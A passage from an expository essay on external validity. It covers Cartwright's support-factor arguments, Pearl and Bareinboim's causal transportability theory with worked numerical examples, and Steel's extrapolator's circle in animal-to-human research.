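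So the policy probably raised scores in California, though by less than in Tennessee. The true gap may be wider than the reported one, because Jepsen and Rivkin measured effects relative to the spread of school averages, which tends to make the effects look larger.

Shortages were worse in some places than in others. A 2002 study from the Public Policy Institute of California found that mathematics scores in mostly black schools in Los Angeles fell by nearly 15% after the reform, while scores in similar schools in five other large districts rose by nearly 15%. The study suggested that the reform had worsened the shortage of qualified teachers in the city's poorest schools. Jepsen and Rivkin later estimated gains for every group of schools they examined, though the gains were smaller in poor schools at first. California's results are better evidence that support factors vary from school to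 school than that they were missing across the whole state.

It is also unclear whether good teaching is a support factor for small classes. Cartwright and Stegenga treat the two as slices of the same pie, so that a small class would do little for pupils with a poor teacher. Jepsen and Rivkin's model adds the two effects together, so that a small class helps just as much whoever teaches it, but they did not test which view is right. If the effects do add up, a school that can find only new teachers should still expect its pupils to do better in classes of 20 than of 30.

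The Tennessee trial could not have revealed how some of California's gains came about. Gilraine, Macartney and McMillan (2020), in *Estimating the Direct and Indirect Effects of Major Education Reforms*, estimate that smaller classes directly raised mathematics scores by 0.11 standard deviations, and that scores rose by another 0.16 because the reform drew pupils from private schools into public ones. Some of these pupils had higher scores to begin with, and they probably also helped their classmates learn.

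### Nutrition in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

The Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project in India gave food to poor families and taught mothers how to feed their children better. Malnutrition fell significantly. Bangladesh then adopted a similar programme, but the World Bank's evaluation department found that it had no significant effect on infants' nutrition.

In *Evidence, External Validity and Explanatory Relevance*, Cartwright uses this case to distinguish two kinds of search. A horizontal search looks for the other factors that must be present for the policy to work. Knowing what a child should eat is no use to a mother who can't afford the food, which is why the programme supplied food as well as advice. A vertical search looks for the right level of abstraction at which to describe the policy and its support factors, so that the same principle holds in both places.

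The planners in effect relied on a principle that stayed close to what the programme did:

- **Principle 1:** Teaching mothers about nutrition and giving them supplementary food improves their children's nutrition.

This was true where the programme had succeeded but false in Bangladesh. Families there often used the extra food as a substitute for the child's usual share, which then went to someone else. The food was supposed to give mothers the means to act on what they had learned, and it didn't do so. Cartwright therefore moves to a more abstract principle:

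- **Principle 2:** Teaching mothers about nutrition improves their children's nutrition if the mothers have sufficient resources to use what they learn.

This principle also runs into trouble, because it assumes that mothers decide what children eat. In rural Bangladesh, men do the shopping. Some women live with their husband's mother, who is then in charge of the household's domestic affairs, and in the more conservative areas these women were less likely to take part in the programme. Cartwright's third version does not mention mothers:

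- **Principle 3:** Better nutritional knowledge improves a child's nutrition when the people who have it also have sufficient resources, control which food the family buys, control who gets it, and put the child's interests first in both decisions.

Mothers in Tamil Nadu fitted this description, but many in Bangladesh did not. Hardie and Cartwright give a simpler explanation, that the mother-in-law runs the family in Bangladesh and should have received the food and the lessons. The evaluator Howard White, whose account Cartwright quotes, says only a sizeable minority of women live with their mothers-in-law. Men's shopping habits may have mattered in many more homes.

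A description can be too abstract as well as too concrete. Cartwright discusses British child-welfare services that press fathers to attend parenting classes. "Father" may be too abstract if the classes help only when the man lives with the child. But "making fathers attend classes" may be too concrete, because it could be a way of informing carers, a public humiliation, or both, and these could have opposite effects on the child. She knows of no general method for finding the right level of abstraction, and thinks it takes both theory and local knowledge.

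The Bangladesh case looks easier in hindsight than it was. All three principles fit the success in Tamil Nadu, so planners could not tell from it which one to rely on. The third principle fits the failure in Bangladesh, but it is still a hypothesis. A programme that also taught husbands and mothers-in-law would test it better.

### Looking for missing factors in advance

Planners in Bangladesh could have found out who bought the food by asking, but they needed a reason to ask. Cartwright and Hardie recommend a pre-mortem, in which planners imagine that the policy has already failed and try to explain why. In California, this might have led planners to consider the supply of teachers. Cartwright and Hardie say the exercise guards against the temptation to overlook a question because the answer is likely to be unwelcome. They present it as a practical tip without much theory behind it.

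It also helps to ask how the policy is supposed to work. Cameras in a car park might reduce theft by deterring thieves, in which case thieves need to see them. Or they might help the police catch thieves in the act, in which case it is better to hide them, and enough officers must be nearby to make an arrest.

A pre-mortem should also cover changes the policy itself will cause, such as the rush to hire teachers in California. Cartwright and Stegenga give the example of bicycle helmets. Some studies have found fewer head injuries among cyclists who wear helmets, but injuries did not clearly fall in places that made helmets compulsory. Differences between the studies may explain part of this discrepancy. There is also some evidence that drivers leave less room for cyclists in helmets, and that cyclists take more risks when wearing one.

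The World Bank review is positive about the pre-mortem but criticizes the book for ignoring other tools. These include mechanism experiments, which test one link in a causal chain, and studies of how effects differ between people.

*Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025), a guide from Durham University, offers a more systematic method. Planners first draw the steps by which the policy should lead to the outcome. For each step, they list the support factors, the "derailers" that could stop it, the "detractors" that could weaken it, and any safeguards against these.

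One of their examples is a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados, which was supposed to make shops raise their prices and customers buy less. For the price itself to put customers off, they have to notice the rise and mind it more than they enjoy the drink. But the government also presented the tax as a health measure, so higher prices might work by reminding people of the government's health warnings. For that to happen, customers have to care about their health, remember the warnings and connect the price rise with the tax. One detractor was that manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the drinks, so they did not need to raise prices as much. The guide admits that planners could hardly have prevented this.

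According to the guide, each step in support of the second premise of the effectiveness argument should rely on a "tendency principle", a loose generalisation about what a cause tends to contribute, such as "people avoid things they think will hurt them". Planners then check whether local laws, institutions and customs allow the principle to operate. They also look for evidence that the cause and the effect occur, that the effect has the right size and timing, and that no other cause accounts for it. Some of this evidence is available only after the policy has started.

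They should also say why each fact they use is relevant. Suppose someone claims that wind blew the tiles off a roof and cites a high reading from a nearby wind gauge. The reading is relevant only if such gauges are reliable, so finding that this one is badly rusted would weaken the case even if the reading was recorded accurately.

### How doubt accumulates

Cartwright often says that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, but an argument with several doubtful premises can be weaker than that. Suppose an official is 90% sure that the policy worked in the study setting, 80% sure that it can play the same role at home, and 70% sure that the support factors are present. If the three premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, or about 50%. Otherwise, it could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

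On these invented figures, a survey of local conditions could help more than a better trial. A perfect trial would raise the first figure to 100% and the total to 56%. A survey that raised the third figure from 70% to 90% would raise the total to about 65%. Cartwright and Stegenga make the same point without numbers by comparing two policies. One has excellent trial evidence, but nobody knows what support factors it needs. The other has weaker trial evidence but a reasonably well-supported theory of what it needs, and those factors are already in place or cheap to provide. They think it can be sensible to choose the second.

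The 50% is the chance that all the argument's premises are true, which is not quite the chance that the policy will help. A policy can succeed in the target setting even if it never worked in the study setting, or in a way that nobody expected, as when California's smaller classes attracted pupils from private schools. In the 2025 guide, Cartwright and colleagues avoid such calculations and grade support as weak, moderate or strong, because planners rarely have good grounds for exact probabilities. This is reasonable, but these grades can make it hard to see how quickly doubt builds up over a long chain. For example, seven independent steps that are each 90% likely have less than an even chance of all succeeding.

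### Regress, effort and modest conclusions

Cartwright says that nothing counts as evidence until there is evidence that it is evidence. This seems to start a regress, because the further evidence would also need evidence of its relevance. She accepts this and replies that everyone has to stop somewhere, so they should stop at a point they can defend. For example, a glance at the monitor is usually enough to check that a security camera is working, even though thieves in films fake the picture. She borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their boat at sea because they can never put it into dry dock. Setting out the premises of an argument at least shows where it is weak.

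This is a good answer for facts that people can easily check, such as how many qualified teachers a district has. It is less satisfying for the second premise, for a reason Cartwright herself identifies. Trials are most attractive when researchers don't know what else affects the outcome, because randomisation balances the unknown causes on average. But nobody can check whether unknown causes are present in the target setting. This is close to the extrapolator's circle, the problem that checking whether a result carries over may require already knowing the answer in the target setting.

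People who distrust theory propose running more trials in more varied places. Cartwright agrees that this helps, but says it still relies on an induction, like concluding that all swans are white after seeing many white ones. We need grounds for thinking that the policy's causal role is the kind of thing that carries over, and for judging how far it does. Another suggestion is to run a trial in the target setting. She thinks this could give good evidence, but the people in the trial may not be representative of everyone the policy will reach, and the causes may have changed by the time the policy starts.

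Another complaint is that the method asks too much of busy officials. Cartwright and Stegenga reply that people reason like this all the time. Before washing a dirty striped T-shirt in hot water, Cartwright considered whether it was cotton, what had stained it, whether the stripes would run and whether a dark sock had got into the machine. A policy's outcome will also depend on such factors, so officials who don't list them are still assuming that they will be favourable. But most people have done laundry many times and know what can go wrong, while officials may have no such experience of a new policy. Cartwright and colleagues concede that the evidence maps in their 2025 guide may look daunting, but point out that statistical tests are just as long when written out in full. They believe their method will improve evaluations, but the guide does not compare predictions made with and without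 it.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the policy will help some people in the target setting. If 100 people gain ten points each and 900 lose two points each, the conclusion is true, but the average falls by 0.8 points. Cartwright acknowledges this and adds a condition for predicting an average improvement, which is that any harm in the target setting must not outweigh the benefit. Even a real improvement can look like a failure if other causes are making things worse at the same time, because people tend to compare the result with how things were before.

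A forecaster usually wants to know how large the effect will be, but the effectiveness argument does not give its size, because it requires only that some people have the support factors. To calculate that size, the forecaster would also need to know how the effect varies with those factors and how common each combination of them is in the target setting.

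## Transportability in causal diagrams

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have developed a theory of when a forecaster can calculate the size of an effect in a new setting, and what information that requires. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that earlier writers mostly listed threats, or things that can go wrong when a result is applied to a new setting. They suspect that listing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. They aim to state the assumptions that would justify carrying a result over.

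### Equations and arrows

The theory describes each mechanism with a structural equation, which gives the value of one variable from its direct causes. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use the example of a clinic that offers two treatments, 0 and 1. Let u be a patient's position in the age ranking, from 0 for the youngest to 1 for the oldest. Let x be the treatment, and let y be 1 if the patient recovers. With one free number in the example set to 0.1, the equations are:

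- x = 1 if u is below 0.8, and x = 0 otherwise.
- y = 1 if u is below 0.4 − 0.1x, and y = 0 otherwise.

So doctors give treatment 0 only to the oldest fifth of patients, and none of them recover. Of the patients on treatment 1, 37.5% recover. Treatment 1 therefore looks better in the clinic's records, but 40% of patients would recover if everyone got treatment 0, against 30% if everyone got treatment 1. Giving everyone the same treatment is an intervention, which replaces the equation for x with a fixed value and leaves the other equation alone, as nailing down Woodward's barometer did.

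A causal diagram shows which variables depend on which, but not the numbers. An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and a dashed two-headed arc joins variables that share a hidden cause. If the clinic's records omit age, its diagram has an arrow from X to Y and an arc between them. To represent an intervention on X, we delete every arrow or arc that points into X. Leaving out an arrow is a strong claim, because it means one variable has no direct effect on another.

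The diagram also shows which variables are independent. Two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked. Knowing the value of a variable in the middle of a causal chain blocks the path through it, and so does knowing the value of a common cause. A common effect, by contrast, blocks a path until we learn its value or the value of something it affects. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but once we know that at least one came up tails, seeing heads on one tells us that the other is tails.

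### Selection nodes

To compare two settings, Pearl and Bareinboim add selection nodes, drawn as squares labelled S, to a causal diagram. An arrow from S into a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between the settings, either in its equation or in how common its unmeasured causes are. Leaving out the arrow is a claim that the mechanism is the same in both. S only marks the parts of the model that might differ and, as *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) explains, is not an ordinary random variable.

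If P describes the study setting and P∗ the target setting, the effect we want is P∗(y|do(x)). Pearl and Bareinboim write this as P(y|do(x), s), where s means "in the target setting". They can then use the ordinary rules of probability to condition on the setting like any other fact about the case.

In the earlier reading example, the second town's council enrolled every child, while the first town relied on volunteers. We represent that difference with a single selection node, S, pointing only into enrolment. An intervention on enrolment deletes the arrows into it, including the one from S, so the ten-point effect carries over. A third town whose teachers could not run the programme would need a selection node pointing into the test results. If we had no reason to think the settings shared any mechanism, we would have to draw an arrow from S into every variable, and we could learn nothing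 about the target from the study.

### The definition and the criterion

Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable if P∗(y|do(x)) can be computed uniquely from the causal diagram, the observed frequencies in the study setting, the results of experiments there, and the observed frequencies in the target setting. If two models fit the diagram and all the data but imply different effects in the target setting, the effect is not transportable.

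To find out whether an effect is transportable, we can use the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. Each rule applies only if X and W block every path between Z and Y after we delete certain arrows from the diagram. Here Y is the outcome, X is the set of variables we intervene on throughout, W is the set of other variables we condition on, and Z is the set of variables whose observation or intervention the rule adds, removes or exchanges.

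1. We can ignore an observation, so that P(y|do(x), z, w) = P(y|do(x), w), if they block the paths after we delete the arrows into X.
2. We can treat an action as an observation, so that P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), z, w), if they block the paths after we delete the arrows into X and out of Z.
3. We can ignore an action, so that P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), w), if they block the paths after we delete the arrows into X and into Z, except for any part of Z that affects W.

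An effect is transportable if the rules of do-calculus can turn P(y|do(x), s) into an expression in which no term contains both s and a do. Researchers can then estimate the terms with a do from experiments in the study setting and the terms with an s from observational data in the target setting.

### Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment on people of each age. Someone wants to apply the results to New York, where people are older. Age affects both who seeks treatment and how they fare. If age distribution is the only relevant difference between the cities, the diagram needs one selection node, pointing into age.

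The derivation takes three steps. We begin by splitting the target effect by age, z:

P(y|do(x), s) = Σ P(y|do(x), z, s) P(z|do(x), s)

The sign Σ means adding up over all ages. Age blocks the only path from S to the outcome, so rule 1 removes s from the first term. The treatment doesn't change anyone's age, so rule 3 removes do(x) from the second. This gives the transport formula:

P∗(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) P∗(z)

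Suppose the treatment raises a health score by 2 points in young people and 10 in old people, and that 30% of people in Los Angeles are old. The average effect there is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 points. If 60% of New Yorkers are old, the average effect in New York is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 points. Researchers can calculate the New York effect without running a trial there, but only if the Los Angeles trial reported results by age and included people of every age found in New York.

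Demographers have reweighted figures in this way for more than a century. Pearl and Bareinboim add an account of when doing so is legitimate, and their next example shows why one is needed. Suppose neither city recorded age, but both recorded people's language skills, which improve with age and have no effect on the treatment or the outcome. High skills are more common in New York. This could be because New Yorkers are older, or because they learn earlier in life. The figures below, which are invented, show how the two explanations compare.

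| | Los Angeles | New York, if people learn earlier | New York, if people are older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are old | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Old people with high skills | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Young people with high skills | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| All people with high skills | 41% | 62% | 62% |
| True average effect | 4.4 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

In both versions of New York, the share of people with high skills is 62%. If people there learn earlier, the selection node points into language skills, and the correct formula makes no adjustment:

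P∗(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x))

If people in New York are older, the selection node points into age, and we have to reweight the result by age, which nobody measured. In Los Angeles, the average effect is about 7.3 points among people with high language skills, most of whom are old, and 2.4 among the rest. Reweighting these figures by language skills in New York instead gives an estimate of 5.4 points, which is too high if New Yorkers learn languages earlier and too low if they are older.

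No amount of data on treatment, outcome and language skills could show which version is true. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one, because the right formula depends on why the populations differ. Adjusting a base rate for whatever differences happen to be on record can therefore give a wrong estimate.

### Surrogate markers

In Pearl and Bareinboim's third example, the variable that differs lies on the path between treatment and outcome. Doctors often use such a variable as a surrogate for an outcome that takes too long or costs too much to measure. Suppose a long drug trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease. Other companies then start selling products that lower cholesterol, so the trial's figures go out of date.

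To put invented numbers on this, say 60% of people who took the drug in the trial had low cholesterol afterwards. Of these, 10% developed heart disease, compared with 30% of the others on the drug, so the overall rate was 18%. A few years later, 90% of the people taking the drug have low cholesterol, against 70% of the whole population. The correct formula weights the trial results by cholesterol levels among people who now take the drug:

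P∗(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) P∗(z|x)

If everyone took the drug, this predicts that 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12% of people would have heart disease. Reusing the trial result would give 18%, and weighting by cholesterol in the whole population, as in the age example, would give 16%. To find the drug's effect, we would repeat the calculation for people not taking it.

The formula allows for hidden factors that affect both drug-taking and heart disease, but not for hidden factors that affect both drug-taking and cholesterol. If people who eat well are more likely to take the drug, part of that 90% is due to diet. The formula also assumes that no selection node points into heart disease. A new product that lowered cholesterol but strained the heart would violate this assumption.

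### When no formula exists

Some effects are not transportable, however much data there is. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves this using two sets of equations for a very small diagram, in which treatment and outcome share a hidden cause and a selection node points into the outcome.

Suppose half of all people carry a hidden trait and, outside experiments, those people and no others take a certain treatment. In the study city, people fall ill if they have the trait without the treatment or the treatment without the trait. An experiment there finds that half of people fall ill if everyone takes the treatment, and half if nobody does. In the target city, everyone is ill. This could be because everyone there falls ill with or without the treatment, or because the pattern is reversed, so that people fall ill if they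 have both the trait and the treatment, or neither. Both explanations fit all the data, because the trait and the treatment always go together outside experiments. But if everyone in the target city took the treatment, all of them would be ill under the first explanation and only half under the second.

If the treatment and the outcome shared no hidden cause, researchers could estimate the effect from the target city's own records and wouldn't need the study.

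Bareinboim and Pearl had already published a necessary and sufficient condition for transportability in 2012, together with a complete algorithm, which finds a transport formula for an effect whenever one exists. When the algorithm fails, the diagram contains a structure that guarantees the existence of two conflicting models like those in the story. The do-calculus is complete in the same sense, so if its rules cannot produce a formula, no other derivation can. The researcher then needs more data or stronger assumptions, such as that the treatment adds the same amount to everyone's outcome, which the general theory does not assume.

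In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) criticises the usual practice of averaging many studies as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposes taking from each study only the parts it shares with the target. One study might supply the effect at each age, and another might supply the link between a drug and cholesterol. Combining studies in this way can sometimes give an answer when no single study can.

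### Observed frequencies

A base rate is an observed frequency and not an effect, so forecasters often need a different version of the theory. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, defined one, and Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions*, supplied a complete algorithm for it. A frequency is statistically transportable if we can compute it for the target from full observations of the study setting, observations of some variables in the target, and the causal diagrams. The simplest formula has the same shape as the one for age, but without the do:

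P∗(y) = Σ P(y|z) P∗(z)

Say an insurer knows that in one city, 10 in every 1,000 wooden houses and 2 in every 1,000 brick houses have a fire each year. A fifth of the houses are wooden, so the overall rate is 3.6 per 1,000. In a second city, half the houses are wooden, and the formula gives an overall rate of 6 per 1,000.

This formula is valid only if y is independent of the selection nodes given z, meaning that houses made of the same material have the same chance of a fire in both cities. Suppose people in the second city heat their homes with open stoves, which double the risk in both kinds of house. A selection node now points into fires, and the true rate is 12 per 1,000. The formula still gives 6, and a survey of building materials would not reveal the mistake.

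The formula can also fail because z is an effect of y. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and fever occurs in 90% of them and 10% of the other patients. Half of the feverish patients then have the disease. In another town, the disease causes fever just as often, but only 1% of patients have it, so only about 8% of feverish patients have the disease. Combining the clinic's disease rates for patients with and without fever with the town's fever rate would give an estimate that 6.5% of the town's patients have the disease, rather than the true 1%. A reference class based on symptoms of the outcome is unsafe if the outcome has become more or less common for other reasons.

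As with the reading programme, differences in who gets a treatment matter when we transport a frequency but not when we transport an effect. Correa and Bareinboim describe an internet company that shows different adverts to people of different ages and wants to predict sales in a new country. If only the age distribution differs there, the company can adjust its figures using census data. If the company chooses adverts differently there, it also needs to know how. If customers' buying behaviour differs, it has to collect the data again.

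The share of viewers who buy can change between countries even when only the company's choice of adverts differs. Suppose half of customers are young, and a video advert leads to a sale with 10% of young viewers and 2% of old ones. If the company shows it to 80% of young customers and 20% of old ones, 8.4% of viewers buy. If it reverses those shares in the new country, 3.6% buy, though the advert works as well on each age group as before. The company's choice is also a mechanism, and a selection node can mark any decision-maker who may choose differently in the new setting.

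Pearl and Bareinboim stress that even this purely statistical task needs a causal diagram. Two places can have "deceptively identical" frequencies produced by quite different mechanisms. Matching statistics are therefore weak evidence that a past frequency will still apply if something changes.

A good record in several settings doesn't guarantee success in a new one either. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) compares the error rates of three ways of predicting an outcome in an artificial system with two source settings and one target.

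| What the predictor uses | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome's observed causes and an unstable clue, W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The observed causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A stable effect of the outcome, Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

In the two sources, W reflected a hidden cause of the outcome almost perfectly, so the predictor that used W looked best there. In the target, W was pure noise. A predictor that used only the observed causes was safe but not very accurate, because it ignored the hidden cause. The best predictor in the target used an effect of the outcome that was produced by the same mechanism in the sources and the target. So a useful clue does not have to be a cause, but forecasters need to know whether the mechanism that produces it will change.

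### Bounds when exact transport fails

Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, point out that the do-calculus only determines whether an effect is transportable. If it isn't, or if there is no data from the target, the do-calculus gives no information about the effect's size. Much recent work tries to find a range that must contain the answer. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls a probability partially transportable if the diagram and data confine it to a range narrower than 0 to 1. Jalaldoust and colleagues look for the worst case among all models that fit, such as the highest error rate a predictor could have in the target.

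A range may be very wide if a mechanism can change in any way. Several papers therefore let the user limit how far it can change. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) does this with a number, Λ, that limits how much outcomes can differ between the trial and the target for people with the same recorded characteristics and treatment. When Λ is 1, these outcomes cannot differ, which is the usual assumption. As Λ grows, the range widens until it depends only on the highest and lowest possible outcomes.

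We can apply a rough version of this to house fires by assuming that each kind of house burns between 1/Λ and Λ times as often in the second city as in the first. If Λ is 1, the estimate is 6 per 1,000. If it is 1.5, the range is 4 to 9, and if it is 2, the range is 3 to 12. The true rate of 12 falls outside the range unless the insurer chooses a Λ of at least 2, and the insurer cannot tell from the first city's records which value to choose.

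A forecaster can also ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) considers how strong an unmeasured factor would need to be to reverse the sign of a transported effect. Such a factor has to change how people respond to the treatment and be more common in one population than in the other. If some unmeasured condition were 30 percentage points more common in New York than in Los Angeles, it would have to reduce the effect by 6.8 / 0.3, or about 23 points, in each person who has it to cancel the estimated benefit of 6.8 points in New York. That is more than twice the effect in old people, so a forecaster could be fairly confident that the treatment helps on average, though not that the figure is exactly 6.8.

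Hidden confounding may also bias the study itself. *Nested Sensitivity Envelopes for Transported Quantile Treatment Effects* (2026) uses one number for how strong that confounding might be and another for how much the study and the target might differ. It then bounds the effects on particular quantiles of the outcome, such as the median.

Felekis and colleagues also limit how far the mechanisms can shift, and their method can produce a range of possible answers without any data from the target. In tests on artificial systems and one real ecological dataset, the ranges contained the true answer once the researchers allowed for a shift as large as the real one. Some ranges were too wide to be useful unless the expected direction of the change was also specified. The method is a real advance on simply concluding that a result cannot be transported, but users still have to judge the size of a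 change they have not seen.

Even wide bounds on an action's effect can be enough for a decision. Park and Lee study an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions and learns from the results. They use data from other settings to bound how well each action could do in the target setting, then discard any action that cannot be the best. If one treatment must cure between 50% and 70% of patients and another between 20% and 40%, the agent has no reason to try the second. Their guarantee about the agent's performance depends on these bounds being correct.

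### What the user has to supply

All these results depend on the diagram, which Pearl and Bareinboim say the user has to provide. They admit that knowing which mechanisms two populations share is more demanding than knowing the causal structure of one. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi has criticised the theory for requiring so much knowledge of the target. Researchers can test whether a diagram is compatible with their data, but in the language-skill example, two diagrams can both pass and still require different formulas.

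The statistician Andrew Gelman prefers hierarchical models, which treat the effects in different places as varying around a common average and estimate how much they vary. When Bareinboim asked what guarantees these models offered, Gelman replied, in *Examples of the use of hierarchical modeling to generalize to new settings* (2012), that they offered none and that "there are no guarantees". He also objected to the causal-graph approach's focus on conditional independence. They may disagree less than it sounds, since Bareinboim guarantees only that the answer is right if the diagram is right. Hierarchical models don't require anyone to say which mechanisms are the same, but with only two places there is little evidence of how much effects vary. Gelman would still use one in that case, with a reasonable guess at the variation, which would play much the same role as a choice of Λ.

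*Transportability without Graphs* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to search for sets of variables that would make the outcome independent of the selection nodes, as age did in the first example, so users don't have to draw the full diagram. The method still assumes that both settings share the same unknown diagram.

Pearl and Bareinboim's basic definition also assumes that the same arrows connect the same variables in both settings, though the strength of the effects may differ. This still allows an arrow to be deleted in effect, because a selection node can represent a mechanism that does not depend on one of its usual causes in the target. Correa and Bareinboim also allow a variable to have different direct causes in the two settings.

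Differences between populations are harder to handle when they reverse a causal arrow. Suppose one town's council fixes the number of police officers, which affects crime, while another town hires officers in response to crime. A single diagram for both towns would need arrows in both directions, and the theory does not allow such loops. Pearl and Bareinboim leave these cases aside.

A setting can also be so new that nobody knows which arrows to draw. The cautious response is to add a selection node wherever a mechanism might have changed, but each node reduces what the study can contribute. Leaving the nodes out gives a more precise answer, but the forecaster then needs some way of knowing that the mechanisms are the same.

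## How to know whether two settings share a causal structure

The most direct way to find out whether two settings share a mechanism is to study it in both, but a forecaster who could study it fully in the target setting would not need evidence from the study setting. This problem became prominent in arguments about animal experiments.

LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, argue that a result in rats supports a conclusion about people only if no difference between the two species matters to the result. Species can differ in ways that matter even when their organs do the same job. Rats, pigs and people can all dispose of the chemical phenol, but people process about 80% of it by one chemical reaction and 12% by another, while rats process 45% and 40%, and pigs process 95% by the second. Closely related species can differ too. Tests of whether a chemical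 causes cancer give the same answer in rats and mice for only about 70% of substances. Researchers would therefore have to confirm the similarity by testing people, which animal experiments are supposed to avoid, and by the time they knew enough about the human mechanism to trust the animal, they would already know most of what they had hoped to learn from it.

The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* quotes his point that extrapolation is worthwhile only when we face important limits on what we can learn by studying the target directly. So we have to show that the study setting is a good guide while knowing only part of the target's causal structure. Suppose a treatment X works in a study by raising Z, which in turn raises the outcome Y. If we confirm that X raises Z and Z raises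 Y in the target, we have shown that the result carries over, but we have also shown, without using the study, that X raises Y there.

One way to avoid the circle is to assume that results carry over unless we have a reason to think otherwise, which Steel calls simple induction. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least, because we are then unaware of any differences.

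Another way is to rely on the model's track record. The philosopher Ronald Giere pointed out that all of the roughly thirty agents known to cause cancer in people also cause it in rats at high doses. LaFollette and Shanks reply that, in one set of tests, rats also developed cancer from 19 of 20 substances that probably don't cause it in people. A test that is positive for almost everything will catch nearly every real carcinogen, but a positive result is weak evidence that a new chemical causes cancer in people. Even if rats and people had responded alike to 80% of past chemicals, that record would support a forecast about a new one only if the past chemicals were representative. If most of them came from a single chemical family, the record might apply only to that family, which is another case of the reference class problem.

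### Comparing only some of the stages

According to *Models and mechanisms*, an account of extrapolation has to work even when the two settings differ in ways that matter and we have only limited information about the target setting. Steel proposes comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the study setting by predicting what traces each stage would leave and checking for them. They then compare the two settings only at the stages where an important difference is likely. They can skip an earlier stage if any important difference there would show up at a later, observable stage.

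Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates this with a chain of causes, where C is exposure to a poison and Y is cancer:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Suppose C can affect Y only through E, which makes E a bottleneck. If exposure to C changes E in the target as it does in the study setting, the stages between C and E are either the same in both settings or differ in ways that don't stop C from affecting E, so researchers don't have to examine X, A, Z and B separately. They still need a reason to think that E leads to Y in the target, but this is one link instead of six.

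Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds that grow on food. They caused cancer in rats, but researchers had not found the same effect in mice. Liver cancer was more common among people exposed to aflatoxins, but many of these people also had hepatitis B, a major cause of the disease. A trial exposing people to aflatoxins would have been unethical, so researchers wanted to know whether people responded more like rats or mice.

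Researchers compared how mice, rats and people break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified the resulting product extremely effectively, but rats and people did not. In rats, the remaining product bound to the DNA of liver cells, and these cells had unusually high rates of a particular mutation. Human cells exposed in the laboratory had the same kind of mutation. The mutation also appeared in activated cancer-promoting genes in exposed rats, but not in unexposed rats.

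The rat was therefore the better guide. Someone who compared only the first phase might have expected mice to be at least as vulnerable as rats, so it was important to compare later steps in the chain too. Choosing animals by relatedness would not have worked well either, since LaFollette and Shanks report that one aflatoxin's effect is more similar in rats and monkeys than in rats and mice.

Human cells also had more of the bound product on their DNA than rat cells did, which suggests that people may be at least as vulnerable as rats. But Trott points out that the rat cells were in living animals and the human cells were in a dish, so the difference might be due to that rather than to the species.

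Reiss (2010), in a review of *Across the Boundaries*, questioned whether this research avoided the circle. Much of the evidence did come from people or their cells. But the rats probably added something the human evidence could not, because researchers could follow the process in them from controlled exposure to tumours. That gave the researchers a reason to look for one particular mutation in human cells and to worry when they found it.

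### Mechanisms that exist only in the target

Steel's argument also assumes that the cause does not promote the outcome by one route and prevent it by another, as Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing*. If this is true, and the mechanism is intact in at least some members of the target population, the cause promotes the outcome there. As with Cartwright's effectiveness argument, we can't infer from this how large the effect will be.

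A drug trial described in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* shows how an additional mechanism can make a forecast fail. The antibody TGN1412 activates immune cells by binding to a receptor on their surface. The monkeys used to test the drug tolerated it, and the part of their receptor outside the cell is the same as in people. Researchers then gave six volunteers one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys, and all six had a catastrophic immune reaction. This was probably because the type of cell behind the reaction has the receptor in people but not in those monkeys.

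The mechanism that researchers had studied in monkeys also existed in people, but people had a second mechanism, which the drug triggered. Comparative process tracing can miss this kind of difference because a bottleneck in the study setting may not be one in the target. To rule out a second mechanism, researchers need information about the target that the study could not have given them.

### When the original study becomes redundant

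Khosrowi argues that the circle also affects methods popular among economists, which reweight a study's result to match the target population, much as transport formulas do. Reweighting doesn't help if a characteristic such as age changes the effect by a different amount in the target, or if the cause doesn't act on the outcome there at all.

Khosrowi uses a simple equation to show the problem:

Y = c + bX + gWX + v

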